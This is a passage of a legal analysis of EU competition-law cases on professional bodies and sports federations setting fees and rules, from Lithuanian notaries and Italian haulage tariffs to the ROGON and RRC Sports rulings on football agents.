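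### The Lithuanian notaries and the top of the minister's range

A week before *Em akaunt BG*, the Court had ruled in *Lietuvos notaru rūmai and Others* on Lithuanian notaries, a profession with closer ties to the state. According to Advocate General Pitruzzella (2023), the Minister for Justice decided how many notaries there should be and where they should work. Every notary had to belong to the Chamber of Notaries, and the minister approved the Chamber's statute.

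The minister also set notaries' fees, in agreement with the finance minister and the Chamber. By law, the fees had to be high enough to keep notaries economically independent and to let them employ qualified staff and serve clients well. The minister's scale set a minimum and a maximum fee for each service. The Chamber's own statutory task was the more general one of ensuring that notaries followed uniform practices.

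Between August 2012 and January 2017 the Chamber's governing body, the Presidium, adopted four decisions, which it called clarifications. They covered cases where it was unclear how to calculate the fee, such as a mortgage over several properties or one whose parties had not stated the property's value. According to the Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania, the competition authority found that the clarifications fixed the highest possible fee in every case. Previously, two notaries could have charged different fees for the same mortgage within the minister's range, but the clarifications left clients no reason to compare fees.

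The Chamber argued that it had only done what the law required. Pitruzzella recorded its argument that the clarifications made practice uniform, advised notaries, shielded them from unjustified liability and protected consumers by treating them equally. The Chamber added that the minister had known about the decisions and had not challenged them, although he could have asked a court to annul them. This defence had some substance, since the Chamber had to send such decisions to the ministry within five working days, and the fees stayed within limits that the minister had set. The competition authority accepted that the minister had tacitly consented, but treated this only as a reason to reduce the fine.

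The Court of Justice also rejected the Chamber's defence. It classified the Chamber as an association of undertakings because notaries alone elected the Presidium and the state did not appear to take part in its decisions. The Lithuanian courts could review whether those decisions were lawful, but this did not amount to effective state control. The clarifications led directly to horizontal price-fixing, so the Chamber could not invoke its legitimate aims to justify them. Although the minister had allowed notaries to charge the highest fee, the profession was not entitled to decide that all of them would charge it.

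Lithuania's Competition Council had fined the Chamber €88,400 and the eight members of the Presidium between €100 and €20,800 each. The Court held that the Council could not fine notaries merely for sitting on the governing body. But the Council could base the association's fine on the turnover of all its members in the affected market, including those who had not taken part in the infringement. An association can therefore face a much larger fine than its own budget would suggest. MLex's *Lithuanian chamber of notaries breached competition rules, national court says* (2024) reported in November that the Lithuanian Supreme Administrative Court had upheld the Chamber's fine and cancelled those on the Presidium members.

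### Should a duty to protect quality give an order more room?

The argument for treating professional orders more generously is that most clients cannot judge whether a lawyer has drafted a contract well or a geologist has properly assessed the risk of a landslide. If they choose on price alone, careful practitioners may lose work to careless ones. Legislatures have made professional orders responsible for standards, and minimum fees are one way to maintain those standards. Vandendaele (2019) notes that Member States have legislated on minimum and maximum prices to protect the quality of services. If a parliament can do this, it seems odd to forbid the body it put in charge of the profession from doing the same.

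The Court treated consumer guarantees as a legitimate aim in the geologists' case. In 2024 it decided that quality can never justify price-fixing under the exception, but it did not find that minimum fees fail to improve quality. It said experience shows that price-fixing reduces output and raises prices, which harms consumers in particular. An order that fixes fees therefore cannot use the exception, even if it has evidence that the fees improve quality.

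Parliaments have more freedom than professional bodies to regulate prices. In his comment on the Wolters Kluwer post about the 2023 judgments, Steve Weatherill pointed out that EU free movement rules let a state justify price regulation by wider public aims. He thought the court was less receptive to such arguments under competition law in the January 2024 rulings, and saw in them a new scepticism about private regulators. There is good reason to treat the two differently, because a parliament answers to clients as well as lawyers, whereas the members of Bulgaria's Supreme Council were chosen only by lawyers, who benefit from higher fees.

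Wolters Kluwer's *Wouters Exception for Hardcore Price Fixing?*, a commentary on the notaries' case, defends the Court on similar grounds. It argues that almost any supposed public interest could otherwise excuse a cartel, and that legislation is usually the better way to pursue general interests. This argument is persuasive where the state can easily set fees itself, as Lithuania's minister already did. It is less persuasive where an order has strong evidence that very low fees lead to dangerous work, because a court cannot consider that evidence under the exception.

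The order could still make this argument under Article 101(3), but it would then have to show a benefit for each group of users. The Bulgarian tariff shows how hard this would be. It applied to people who had lost a case and had to pay the other side's lawyer, and they gain very little from that lawyer being good.

The 2024 rulings do not prevent an order from protecting quality in other ways, such as entrance exams, training or discipline. A fee rule is more open to challenge. If the geologists' code in practice stopped them from charging less than the old scales, a court would now probably treat it as price-fixing and refuse to consider the exception. If geologists were free to negotiate, and dignity was only one of several factors in setting fees, the order could still try to justify the code. The Lazio court's doubts about the evidence would therefore matter more today than they did in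 2011.

### Bulgaria's new arrangement

Bulgaria has since changed its law. *Case C-588/26, Tetilovi*, on the site EU Law Radar, describes a claim by Eurobank Bulgaria against two people. Bulgarian procedure requires a representative for any defendant who cannot be found. Under the amended law, the regional bar council, rather than the judge, appoints this representative and sets the fee, and the judge is bound by both decisions. The court in Blagoevgrad has referred 25 questions to the Court of Justice, including whether this is a permissible way to avoid the effects of *Em akaunt BG*, given that the bar councils act under a regulation that the Supreme Council adopted jointly with the Ministry of Justice.

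EU Law Radar considers that the legislature has merely moved the power to apply the tariff from the courts to the bar, and doubts that this makes the tariff lawful. But it does not discuss the ministry's part in the regulation, which could be important. If the ministry only signs what the bar proposes, the fees will probably still count as the bar's decision. If the law sets precise public-interest criteria and the ministry can impose different figures, Bulgaria will have a much better argument that the fees are a public measure, to which the case-law on professional price-fixing does not apply.

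## The Italian road haulage committee: who sits on the body and who has the last word

The Bulgarian bar and the Lithuanian notaries failed to show that their prices were public measures, because the state did not control how they set those prices. In 2014, the Court of Justice had explained what state control requires in a dispute about a ten-member Italian committee, the Osservatorio sulle attività di autotrasporto, or road haulage observatory. The committee set hauliers' minimum prices, and the law required it to do so in the interests of road safety. Two of its members represented the state. The Court nevertheless treated it as an association of undertakings and rejected the safety argument.

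### How the committee came to set prices

From 1974 Italy had compulsory haulage tariffs, with a maximum and a minimum price for each service. In 2005 it replaced them with free bargaining, subject to some regulation, and created two new bodies. One was the Consulta, a council of 102 members that advised on haulage policy. Sixty members came from associations of hauliers and their customers, 36 from state authorities and six from majority state-owned bodies. The other was the Osservatorio, which sat within the Consulta. According to the European Court of Justice's *API* (2014), the Consulta's president chose the Osservatorio's ten members from among Consulta members with expertise in statistics and economics. The Osservatorio originally monitored compliance with road safety and social security rules, and kept an up-to-date record of trade customs for oral haulage contracts.

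Italy began to move away from free bargaining in 2008. Article 83a of Decree-Law No 112 provided that a customer who hired a haulier orally could not pay less than the minimum operating costs, and gave the Osservatorio the task of fixing them. Later amendments extended the minimum to written contracts on grounds of safety. For those contracts, the associations of hauliers and customers had nine months to agree on the figures. If they did not, the task passed to the Osservatorio, and if the Osservatorio did not act, to the transport ministry. The associations reached no agreement, so the Osservatorio adopted its tables of minimum costs on 21 November 2011. A director general at the ministry issued them as a decree the next day.

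The tables covered five classes of vehicle and included fuel, drivers' pay, insurance, tyres, maintenance, motorway tolls and administration. In an example the European Commission gave the Court, the minimum for a vehicle of up to 3.5 tonnes on a journey of 101 to 150 kilometres was 90.9 cents a kilometre. A 120-kilometre delivery therefore had to cost at least about €109, including about €15 for fuel. A haulier who had agreed to less could sue the customer for the difference.

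API, an oil company, asked the regional administrative court for Lazio to annul the tables, as did other customers, including Esso, Shell, several supermarket cooperatives and makers of industrial gases, paper and cement. The Italian competition authority supported them. *Costi minini del trasporto* (2012), a notice from the builders' association ANCE Sardegna Meridionale, says the authority sent an opinion to the ministers and to the Osservatorio's president on 5 March 2012. The trade news site Trasporti-Italia's *Autotrasporto* reported that the authority considered the minimum costs an artificial way of fixing minimum prices. The authority then brought its own case, and the Lazio court referred seven cases to the Court of Justice.

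### The three parts of the test

A tariff that the state really controls is a public measure, even if people from the industry helped to prepare it. To find out whether Italy controlled this one, the Court asked whether private operators had in substance agreed the prices among themselves, and whether the state had handed over its power to set them. The answer depended on who sat on the committee, which criteria bound them and who made the final decision.

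People from an industry can sit on a body that sets prices without turning its decisions into an agreement between firms. The Court accepts this if they are experts independent of the firms concerned and the law obliges them to consider the public interest and the interests of other sectors and users. On the Osservatorio, eight of the ten members represented associations of hauliers or customers, and two represented state authorities. The eight may well have been experts, since the law required knowledge of statistics and economics, but they were not independent. The decree appointed them "as representatives" of the association or firm to which they belonged. The committee decided by majority, and neither official had a veto or a casting vote, so the eight could outvote the two.

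The Court counted the hauliers' and customers' representatives together, as eight members. The Italian Government might have hoped that the customers' presence would help its case, since customers want low prices as much as hauliers want high ones, and a price that both accept is not an ordinary cartel price. The Court did not pursue this argument. Grouping the members together seems right, because both groups represented commercial interests in the haulage trade, and neither represented the other road users whom the minimum costs were supposed to protect.

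The law must also set out the criteria for the decision precisely enough to make the members serve the public interest. The legislation that set up the Consulta and the Osservatorio contained no guiding principles, though Article 83a mentioned road safety and the proper functioning of the market, and required the minimum costs to ensure compliance with the legal safety standards. The Court considered this too vague because it left the members very wide discretion to favour the organisations that had appointed them. The Commission had found an example in the minutes of a meeting. When the members disagreed about what the minimum costs should cover, one objected because of his own association's interests.

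One member's remark at one meeting is a small piece of evidence, and the Court would probably have reached the same result without it. But it shows why vague criteria are a problem. Under those criteria, the member was doing what a representative is appointed to do. If the law had told the committee to calculate tyre costs from the manufacturers' recommended replacement intervals, his colleagues could have replied that his association's interests were irrelevant, and a judge could have checked the figure.

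Finally, the state must keep the last word, and a ministry does not meet this requirement by publishing whatever a committee sends it. The ministry had issued the tables as its own decree, but the Court found no sign in the case file that the public authorities had reviewed the Osservatorio's figures or the criteria behind them, or that anyone had consulted other public bodies before the costs took effect. The decree followed a day after the tables, which left little time for review or consultation.

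The Court concluded that nothing in the law ensured that the Osservatorio would behave "like an arm of the State working in the public interest". It listed these failings together without saying whether any one of them would have been enough on its own. The earlier tariff cases are more helpful on that point, because the bodies in them had different weaknesses and still passed.

### Four tariff cases that went the other way

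Between 1993 and 1998 the European Court of Justice ruled in favour of three tariff bodies in four cases. *Bundesanstalt für den Güterfernverkehr v Gebrüder Reiff GmbH & Co. KG* (1993) concerned road haulage in Germany, and *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Delta Schiffahrts- und Speditionsgesellschaft mbH* (1994) concerned German inland shipping. In both, a company had paid less than the official tariff to have goods moved, and the authorities sued it for the difference. *Centro Servizi Spediporto Srl v Spedizioni Marittima del Golfo Srl* (1995) concerned the committee that proposed Italian haulage tariffs under the old 1974 system. *Librandi* (1998) concerned the same committee after the industry had gained more seats.

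| Body | Members | Criteria in the law | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| German road tariff boards (*Reiff*) | Tariff experts from the industry, free from instructions | Interests of farming, medium-sized firms and weak regions | Minister approves, or sets the tariff himself |
| German freight commissions (*Delta*) | Equal groups of carriers and shippers, free from instructions | Interests of farming, medium-sized firms and weak regions | Minister approves, or sets the tariff himself |
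| Italian central committee (*Spediporto*) | 17 public, 12 industry | Average costs of well-managed firms, market situation, fair return | Minister approves, rejects or amends |
| Italian central committee (*Librandi*) | Industry no longer in the minority | Public-interest criteria defined by law | State keeps its powers |
| Osservatorio (*API*) | 8 hauliers and customers, 2 public | General reference to safety and the market | No review by the state |

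The successful bodies differed most in their membership. On the German road boards, every member came from the trade. The transport minister chose them from names put forward by firms and associations, but the law freed them from orders and instructions. In practice they may not have been very independent. Advocate General Darmon's opinion in *Reiff* (reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu) cited a German writer's point that board members lost their seats if they left the association that had nominated them. That gave them a good reason to keep the association happy. The Court nevertheless accepted the members as independent.

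In *Delta*, the European Court of Justice went further and declined to treat the members of the German freight commissions as agents of their associations, even though German law called them representatives of shipping and shippers rather than experts. It reasoned that they held honorary office, took no instructions and had to consider interests outside their own trade. If carriers and shippers could not agree, an enlarged commission took over, in which an independent chairman and two assessors held three of the five votes.

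Independence in these cases therefore depends more on a member's legal status, meaning the terms of appointment and the duties in the statute, than on where the member works. Appointment by a minister is not enough by itself. In *Reiff* the Court recalled its holding in *BNIC v Clair* that people appointed by a public authority can still make an anticompetitive agreement if they negotiate as representatives of their trade. According to a summary of *Commission v Italy* (1998) on the legal database Lexploria, the members of the Italian customs agents' council who set its compulsory tariff were neither independent experts nor under a legal duty to consider the general interest.

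Like the Osservatorio, the German commissions in *Delta* consisted of carriers and their customers. The Osservatorio might have come close to them if the appointment decree had freed its members from their associations' instructions and the statute had obliged them to consider other road users. Even then, it would not have been subject to ministerial control, unlike the German commissions.

*Librandi* shows that the state does not need most of the seats on the committee if it keeps strong control. The annotated text of the Italian Parliament's *Legge 6 giugno 1974, n. 298* (1974) records that a decree of February 1994 raised the industry's seats on the central committee from 12 to 17, as many as the public members had held in *Spediporto*. The committee decided by majority, and its chairman, a member of the Council of State, had the deciding vote in a tie. As the European Court of Justice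 later summarised *Librandi*, the loss of the public majority did not matter, provided that the tariffs respected the public-interest criteria in the law and the state had not delegated its powers.

The Italian criteria were quite generous to hauliers, since they allowed for a fair return. They were still useful, because a minister or a judge can check "the average cost of a well-managed firm working at normal capacity" against accounts. The Osservatorio's instruction to cover the costs of operating safely gave them much less to check.

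In all four cases the state could change the result. In Germany the transport minister could set the tariff himself if the public interest required it, though for road haulage he needed the economics minister's agreement. The Italian minister had to consult the regions and the sectors concerned and follow guidelines from an interministerial committee on prices. He could send a proposal back, and if the second attempt did not satisfy him either, he could amend the original and bring it into force.

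When the Court contrasted these systems with the Osservatorio, it mentioned that the Osservatorio had no state representative with a veto or a casting vote. A representative who can be outvoted adds little, but the state can keep full control without any representative if decisions take effect only with a minister's consent. In *Delta* the minister was not even entitled to sit on the commissions. He controlled them through his power to approve their decisions or replace them with his own.

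It is less clear whether the state has to use its power. In the German cases and in *Spediporto*, the Court considered what the law allowed ministers to do, not how often they had done it. In *API* it referred to the absence of "actual review", which sounds stricter. The Italian authorities neither reviewed the figures nor kept the power to make the final decision, so the Court did not have to rule on a minister who could overrule a committee but approved everything it proposed.

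MacCulloch (2017), in *State Intervention in Pricing*, reads *API* as allowing industry to take part in regulation, and even influence it, as long as the state controls the "output". This fits the earlier cases well. He adds that a process loses its protection if commercially interested firms have "any level of control" over it. That seems too strict if it includes control over the first draft, since the committee in *Librandi* prepared the tariffs when the industry was no longer in the minority.

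Italy had changed its system before the Court ruled. On 12 September 2012 the law transferred the Osservatorio's tasks to a department of the transport ministry. On the day of the judgment, Ivan Di Costa, a lawyer who had represented hauliers in the case, denied that they had lost. Di Costa (2014), in *Costi minimi di esercizio*, argued that the ruling did not affect the costs the ministry had set. A later ruling gives his view some support. In July 2016 Eccles (2016), in *Italy's freight cost rules don't breach EU law, court rules*, reported that the Court had found Italy's freight cost legislation compatible with EU law, in a dispute between a ham producer and a haulier. This was probably *Salumificio Murru*, a case from Cagliari listed in the Publications Office of the EU's *Affaire C-121/16*. The two rulings are easy to reconcile if the ministry had set the costs in the later case. A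 customer might then have had to pay the same minimum price as before, but lawfully, because a public authority had set it.

### Why road safety did not justify the minimum costs

Since the Osservatorio was an association of undertakings without adequate state control, the minimum costs could be upheld only under the public-interest exception. The Court did not ask whether a haulage committee was the kind of body that could rely on it. It also left open whether the exception could cover a law that imposes a price agreement between competitors, because it thought the justification failed anyway. After the 2024 rulings on lawyers' and notaries' fees, a committee like this could not use the exception at all, since fixing minimum prices is a restriction by object. The Court's reasoning on safety is still useful for rules that do not fix prices.

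MacCulloch presumes that the legislature passed the law because it was worried about a price war, in which hauliers would be tempted to neglect safety to win contracts. A haulier who earns less than it costs to run the lorry has to save money somewhere, perhaps on tyres or the driver's rest. The Court accepted that road safety might be a legitimate objective, but not that minimum prices were an appropriate way to pursue it.

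The main difficulty was that the legislation, as the European Court of Justice observed, referred to road safety only in general terms and did not connect the minimum costs with any improvement in it. A haulier who is paid more can afford to replace worn tyres, but can also keep the money and go on using the old ones. The tables also included tolls and administration, and it is hard to see how covering a haulier's administrative costs makes the roads safer.

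The law was also inconsistent. The minimum was supposed to be the amount below which a haulier could not meet its safety obligations. Yet the parties to a written contract could negotiate freely if the haulier drove no more than 100 kilometres a day, and associations could agree on exceptions for their sectors. These exceptions may have made commercial sense, but a lorry with bad brakes is as dangerous on a short trip as on a long one, so they suggested that the minimum was not based on safety.

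Even if higher prices did help, the rule went further than necessary, because a haulier who charged less had no chance to prove that it complied with every safety rule. Suppose a haulier delivers furniture from Bologna to Milan and would otherwise drive home empty. It can charge very little to carry another customer's goods on the way back, with the same well-maintained lorry and rested driver. The minimum costs prevented this deal, even though it posed no extra danger.

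Finally, the Court noted that more direct rules already existed. EU law limited drivers' weekly working time and night work, required breaks and rest periods, and provided for recording equipment in lorries and roadworthiness tests. The Court thought these rules were more effective and less restrictive, and that rigorous compliance with them could ensure an appropriate level of safety.

A supporter of minimum prices would be most likely to contest this part of the reasoning. If low prices push hauliers to break the rules on rest, and inspectors catch only a few of them, it does not help much that the rules would work if everyone obeyed them. The Court did not discuss how well Member States enforced these rules. But this argument needs evidence, for example that hauliers who charge less have more accidents or break the driving-time rules more often, and the Italian law merely asserted the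 connection. Even good evidence might have supported more inspections as readily as higher prices.

### What a body of industry representatives would have to do differently

An industry body that relies on safety as a justification gains little from having the word in its statute or terms of reference. In *API*, the title of the article that gave the Osservatorio its power included the word "safety", but this did not help to show state control or to justify the prices.

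Without state control, the body has to defend the rule itself, and it is much more likely to succeed if the rule addresses the danger directly. Suppose the Osservatorio had required hauliers to have their brakes inspected every 50,000 kilometres. Hauliers and customers could still have bargained over prices, and the connection with accidents would have been obvious. The requirement might still have restricted competition, because inspections would have been more expensive for small hauliers, but the committee could have pleaded the exception with some hope of success. It would have had to explain why the official roadworthiness tests were insufficient, and it would have been wise to let hauliers show that they kept their brakes safe by another method.

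How members reach their decision also matters. The Osservatorio's minutes became evidence against it because they recorded an objection based on an association's interests. A body would be in a stronger position if its minutes contained accident figures, alternatives and reasons for rejecting them. Members need to show that the rule makes sense for reasons other than their own interests. Hiding those interests would not be enough, since a court would probably suspect them anyway.

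Sometimes the industry does not have to coordinate. MacCulloch describes how British local authorities campaigning against street drinking asked shops to stop selling cheap, strong alcohol. Guidance from the Local Government Association advised them to meet shopkeepers one at a time where possible, not to encourage them by mentioning which others planned to take part, and to let each shop decide independently. If all the shops then dropped the same drinks, there would be less competition in the area, but no agreement between them. This approach is suitable when each firm can reduce the danger by itself, but much less so when a firm that takes precautions loses business to one that does not, which was the fear behind the Italian minimum costs.

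## Football federations and players' agents: regulators without a public mandate

Unlike the professional orders and the Italian haulage committee, sports federations usually have no task assigned to them by law. The International Olympic Committee, the German football federation and FIFA are private associations that decided for themselves which rules their sports needed. The Court of Justice still applied the public-interest exception to the Olympic Committee's anti-doping rules in 2006. It took another twenty years to settle whether a federation could also use the exception for rules about non-members, in this case the players' agents who negotiate contracts and transfers for players and clubs.

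### The swimmers and the Olympic anti-doping rules

In January 1999, the professional long-distance swimmers David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen finished first and second in a World Cup event in Brazil, and both tested positive for nandrolone, a banned anabolic substance. According to the European Court of Justice's *Meca-Medina and Majcen v Commission* (2006), the limit was 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine, and the two samples contained 9.7 and 3.9. The International Swimming Federation, which applied the Olympic anti-doping code to swimming, suspended both men for four years.

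A year after the race, experiments showed that eating certain foods, such as boar meat, can put a person over the limit without any doping. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, a tribunal in Lausanne that hears appeals in sporting disputes, reconsidered the case and halved the suspensions. The swimmers then complained to the European Commission that the Olympic Committee had coordinated the limit with its 27 accredited laboratories, and that the limit had no scientific basis and could exclude innocent athletes. The Commission rejected the complaint in 2002.

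The Court of First Instance, the lower EU court now called the General Court, dismissed the swimmers' action because it considered anti-doping rules purely sporting and therefore outside competition law, although a professional swimmer who cannot compete also loses the chance to earn prize money. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside. A court cannot exclude a rule from Article 101 just by calling it purely sporting, because the rule may still meet the conditions of the prohibition.

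The Court then applied its reasoning from *Wouters* and found that the anti-doping rules were meant to ensure healthy rivalry between athletes, and that some limit on athletes' freedom was inherent in organising competitive sport properly. The rules could still be excessive if they set the threshold too low or the penalties too high. But the swimmers had not said what the right threshold would have been at the time, and the Court ruled against them.

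The Olympic Committee would probably find that last step harder today, because under *CD Tondela* it would have to support the figure of 2 nanograms with evidence. The swimmers had also argued that the committee was protecting its own economic interests, presumably in the value of the Olympic Games. As with the Dutch lawyers, the Court did not treat a possible self-interest as ruling out the justification. It asked whether the rules went further than the proper conduct of sport required.

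The Court did not ask whether any state had given the Olympic Committee its power to make rules. But those rules applied to people who competed in the committee's own branch of sport, so one could still argue that a private body could use the exception only to regulate its own participants.

### Piau and the gap in national law

Agents sell a service to clubs and players, much as recruitment firms do in other industries, and take no part in matches. A federation that regulates them is therefore regulating a business other than its own. Laurent Piau complained to the Commission in 1998 about FIFA's rules on agents. The law firm KSB's *FIFA regulations on occupation of football players’ agents* (2005) explains that he objected to discriminatory restrictions on access to the profession. World Soccer reported that the Commission dropped the complaint after FIFA amended its rules. Piau challenged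 that decision in the Court of First Instance.

In *Urteil des Gerichts (Vierte Kammer)* (2005), the Court of First Instance treated FIFA as an association of undertakings and agents' work as an economic activity that was not part of the specific nature of sport. The court doubted FIFA's authority to regulate that work, because no public authority had delegated the power to it and policing an economic activity is in principle a job for the state. But the court tolerated FIFA's rules, partly because there were almost no national rules on agents. It also accepted that the occupation needed "professionalism and morality" to protect players, whose careers are short.

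This gave FIFA rather fragile support. If FIFA's authority depended on a gap in national law, a country could weaken it by passing a law on agents. The judges accepted that FIFA's licence requirement could qualify for the Article 101(3) exemption, so the judgment did not settle who may use the public-interest exception.

### The German federation's rules for agents

The dispute that produced an answer concerned the Deutscher Fußball-Bund (DFB), which brings together 27 German football associations with more than 25,000 clubs and 7 million members. One of the 27 is the league association, which runs the top two divisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *ROGON* that the DFB's rules apply to everyone who plays professionally, because clubs in the top two divisions must comply with them as members of the league association, and players must accept them in a licence agreement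 before they can play there. The DFB must in turn follow FIFA's rules.

The DFB's regulations on agents took effect on 1 April 2015. They were addressed to clubs and players, who faced penalties for breaking them, but several provisions mainly affected agents:

- Agents had to register and sign a declaration accepting various rules of FIFA, the DFB and the league, as well as the DFB's jurisdiction.
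- An agency that registered as a company also had to register a natural person.
- An agent who helped a club to sign a player could not take a share of the club's proceeds from later transfers.
- Agents could not earn commission on the transfer of a minor.
- Payments to agents had to be disclosed.

In January 2018, a subsidiary of the league association sent clubs a circular about agents who help them sell players. The agent could earn a flat fee or a fee that rose in steps with the transfer price, but not a percentage of that price.

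Some of these rules plausibly protect players. Suppose a club signs a 19-year-old for €1 million and promises his agent 10% of the next transfer fee. If another club offers €20 million for him the following year, the agent would earn €2 million from a move that may not suit the player. But the rule against such promises also saves clubs money, and the federation that wrote it has clubs, but not agents, as members.

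The German footballers' consultancy ROGON, its founder and the Austrian agency MVI challenged the rules in the Frankfurt courts. The appeal court barred the DFB from requiring agents to submit to the federations' rules as a condition of registration, and from banning clubs and agents from agreeing commissions based on a percentage of later transfer fees. It rejected the other claims, and both sides appealed to the Federal Court of Justice.

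### The narrow reading

The German judges were inclined to think that the rules restricted competition, so they had to consider whether the exception applied. They found that the Court of Justice had applied it only to professional bodies with an express power to regulate and to rules about organising sporting activities and competitions, which fell within the federations' competence to govern their internal relations. The DFB had no express power to regulate, and its rules on agents went beyond its internal relations.

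Legal writers disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought a federation could not rely on the exception when it regulated a market not directly concerned with sporting competition and affected firms that were not its members. Others thought any material link with the organisation and proper conduct of a competition was enough. The German judges doubted that the autonomy of sports federations could by itself justify restrictions on an "upstream" market, which supplies something clubs need before they can put on matches.

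A respectable argument for the narrow reading is that clubs have at least some influence over the DFB's rules for them through the associations they belong to, while agents, who sell their services to those clubs, have no vote. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because a professional club must obey a rule even if it was outvoted, and it cannot leave the DFB's system and go on playing in the Bundesliga.

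### Emiliou's condition and the problem of silence

Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou gave his opinions in *ROGON*, *RRC Sports* and *CD Tondela* on 15 May 2025. He thought the exception could cover the DFB's rules but wanted to prevent self-governing bodies from relying on it unconditionally. *Justifications for Anticompetitive Agreements*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post on the three opinions, sets out the safeguards he proposed.

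Point 42 of the Advocate General's *ROGON* opinion sets out the most important condition for a body without a public mandate. Public authorities must either have made the body responsible for pursuing a public interest or have "acknowledged and accepted" that it regulates itself. Recognition would therefore be enough, and the DFB would not need a law in its favour. The Advocate General added in point 63 that authorities can express their acknowledgement "by simple tolerance".

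The Wolters Kluwer post objects that the requirement "has no meaning" if a Member State's silence can satisfy it. Its author would have preferred to require explicit recognition, which would show that a Member State had an interest in protecting the public good in question. Almost every private body could pass Emiliou's test as he finally worded it. For example, a trade association whose rules no minister has noticed has met no official resistance, but that is not evidence that the rules serve the public.

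Tolerance could still be relevant if a court asked what the authorities knew. German ministries almost certainly know that the DFB regulates professional football, and they could propose a law if they found its rules on agents intolerable. Their silence is weak evidence that they accept its role. But even informed silence cannot always justify a decision, since the Lithuanian minister's tacit consent to the notaries' fee decisions did not make them lawful.

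As further safeguards, Emiliou gave weight to transparency and to whether the people affected have a chance of "genuine and meaningful participation" in drafting the rules. The more say agents have, the more likely the restrictions are to be necessary and proportionate. Such participation partly answers the complaint that agents have no vote. A federation that consults them may learn that a shorter waiting period or a narrower disclosure rule would work as well. Consultation is also much easier to prove than official tolerance, since the federation can produce the drafts and the replies.

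Emiliou would also have required a federation's rules to be closely related to its core activity. If the rules affected non-members, the services of those non-members had to have a "direct and significant influence" on that activity. Agents' services easily meet this condition because agents help to decide who plays for which club. The Wolters Kluwer post questions the limit on subject matter and suggests that the International Skating Union could reasonably ban events in Qatar because of the environmental harm caused by cooling a rink in the desert. Emiliou argued that public authorities should balance different public interests, but the post finds this hard to reconcile with letting private bodies regulate in the public interest at all. A skating union knows more than most ministries about how much energy a rink uses, but that knowledge gives it no particular claim to decide how much environmental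 harm a sporting event justifies.

### What the Court decided in ROGON

In its judgment of 9 July 2026, the Court of Justice first found that Article 101 could apply to the DFB's rules. The DFB's immediate members are associations, but the Court looked beyond them to the clubs, which sell tickets, sponsorship and merchandise and hire agents. The cost of agents affects clubs' profits, and agents have some influence over who is in the team, which affects how well clubs compete for spectators and sponsors. The rules could also affect trade between Member States, because they might deter foreign agencies from offering services in Germany.

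The judges did not accept that the rules were purely sporting. Few rules still fall into that category after *Meca-Medina*, and rules about paid services are not among them. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave as examples of purely sporting rules the exclusion of foreign players from national teams and the ranking criteria used to select individual athletes.

The German Government had confirmed that the DFB had no express authorisation, but the Court did not treat this as a bar to the exception. Its final list of conditions, in paragraph 64, does not require a public authority to have assigned or accepted the federation's role. The judges cited Emiliou's opinion on how the football industry works and on when to assess provisions together, but they did not repeat his point about tolerance and so avoided deciding what a government's silence means.

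It makes sense that the exception does not require an express power from the state. A body with such a power and proper state control does not need the exception, so the requirement would have limited the exception to bodies, such as the Dutch Bar, that had the power but were not under enough state control. It is hard to see why the Court would want to reserve the exception for them.

On non-members, the Court went through the conditions one by one and asked whether a rule fails any of them merely because it governs dealings with outsiders. It found that none of them has that effect:

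- Regulating dealings with outsiders is not in itself so harmful that it amounts to a restriction by object.
- A rule that affects outsiders can still pursue a legitimate aim and be suitable for achieving it.
- There may be no less restrictive way to achieve the aim as effectively.
- An effect on outsiders does not by itself eliminate all competition on their market or make the restriction disproportionate.

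The Court went further and said that federations may sometimes have to adopt rules that affect outsiders and have implications for "the ecosystem which they regulate and control". Clubs, federations, players and agents depend on one another, because all lose if matches become unattractive to supporters. The rules on agents therefore could not be treated as unrelated to the integrity of sporting competitions just because they also affected agents' business.

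The Court supported this with the cases on the Italian geologists and the Bulgarian bar, in which professional bodies' rules on minimum fees had affected clients who were not members. These precedents are awkward because the Court has since held that minimum fees cannot benefit from the exception, but they do show that an effect on outsiders had not previously ruled it out. *Wouters* would have been a safer example. As the Wolters Kluwer post points out, the Dutch Bar's ban affected the economic interests of accountants, who did not belong to the Bar.

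Federations could use the word "ecosystem" to justify regulating too many businesses, since broadcasters, bookmakers, kit manufacturers and caterers all have some connection with football. Emiliou's test of direct and significant influence would have excluded the more distant ones at the outset. The Court has no separate test of that kind, so it will have to rely mainly on the necessity condition to exclude them. The DFB could explain how requiring clubs to hire only physiotherapists who accept anti-doping checks protects competitions, but it would have great difficulty explaining why clubs should buy food only from caterers it had approved.

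Lawyers generally read the judgment as favourable to federations. Slaughter and May thought its starting point was more generous than the Court's approach to the European Super League had led people to expect. *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations’ Governance* (Batchelor, Terra and colleagues, 2026) goes further, concluding that rules on outsiders are not restrictions by object if the federation intends them to maintain sporting standards or competitive balance. *ROGON* does not quite support this, because the Court held only that an effect on outsiders is not enough to make a rule a restriction by object, and it left the classification of the DFB's rules to the German judges. Under *CD Tondela*, a rule can be a restriction by object even if it also pursues a legitimate aim.

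The Federal Court of Justice therefore still has to decide whether the DFB's rules are justified. The ban on commission for minors' transfers has an obvious purpose, since it removes an agent's financial reason for moving a child to another club. The obligation to accept the federations' jurisdiction is harder to assess on its own, because its effect on agents depends on the rules they have to accept.

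### FIFA's turn

The following week the Court decided *RRC Sports*, in which an agent and his company had asked a court in Mainz to stop FIFA from enforcing 13 provisions of its Football Agent Regulations. FIFA's Council had adopted the regulations in December 2022. According to Slaughter and May, the Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected a competition-law challenge to them in 2023, but an English tribunal ruled in favour of agents later that year in *CAA Base*.

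FIFA was less likely than the DFB to have a public mandate. It is a worldwide association based in Switzerland, so no EU Member State was likely to have given it the power to regulate agents across borders. If the exception had formally required a public mandate, FIFA could almost certainly not have invoked it.

White & Case report that the Court allowed FIFA to pursue legitimate aims through its regulations even though public authorities had never given it a mandate to regulate in the public interest. The Court's press release on the case, *The Court of Justice rules on whether FIFA's rules relating to agents* (2026), does not mention the mandate, but the firm's reading fits *ROGON*, which does not require public authorisation either. *RRC Sports* seems to have removed most of the doubt that *Piau* had left about FIFA, which can now defend its regulations by their aims and effects, where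 in 2005 it could point to the lack of national rules.

FIFA's chief legal officer, Emilio García Silvero, welcomed the Court's recognition of FIFA's "authority and legitimacy" to regulate agents (FIFA, 2026). He is right that FIFA may make such rules and try to justify them, but that does not make it a public authority, and two of its rules failed outright.

### Which aims counted

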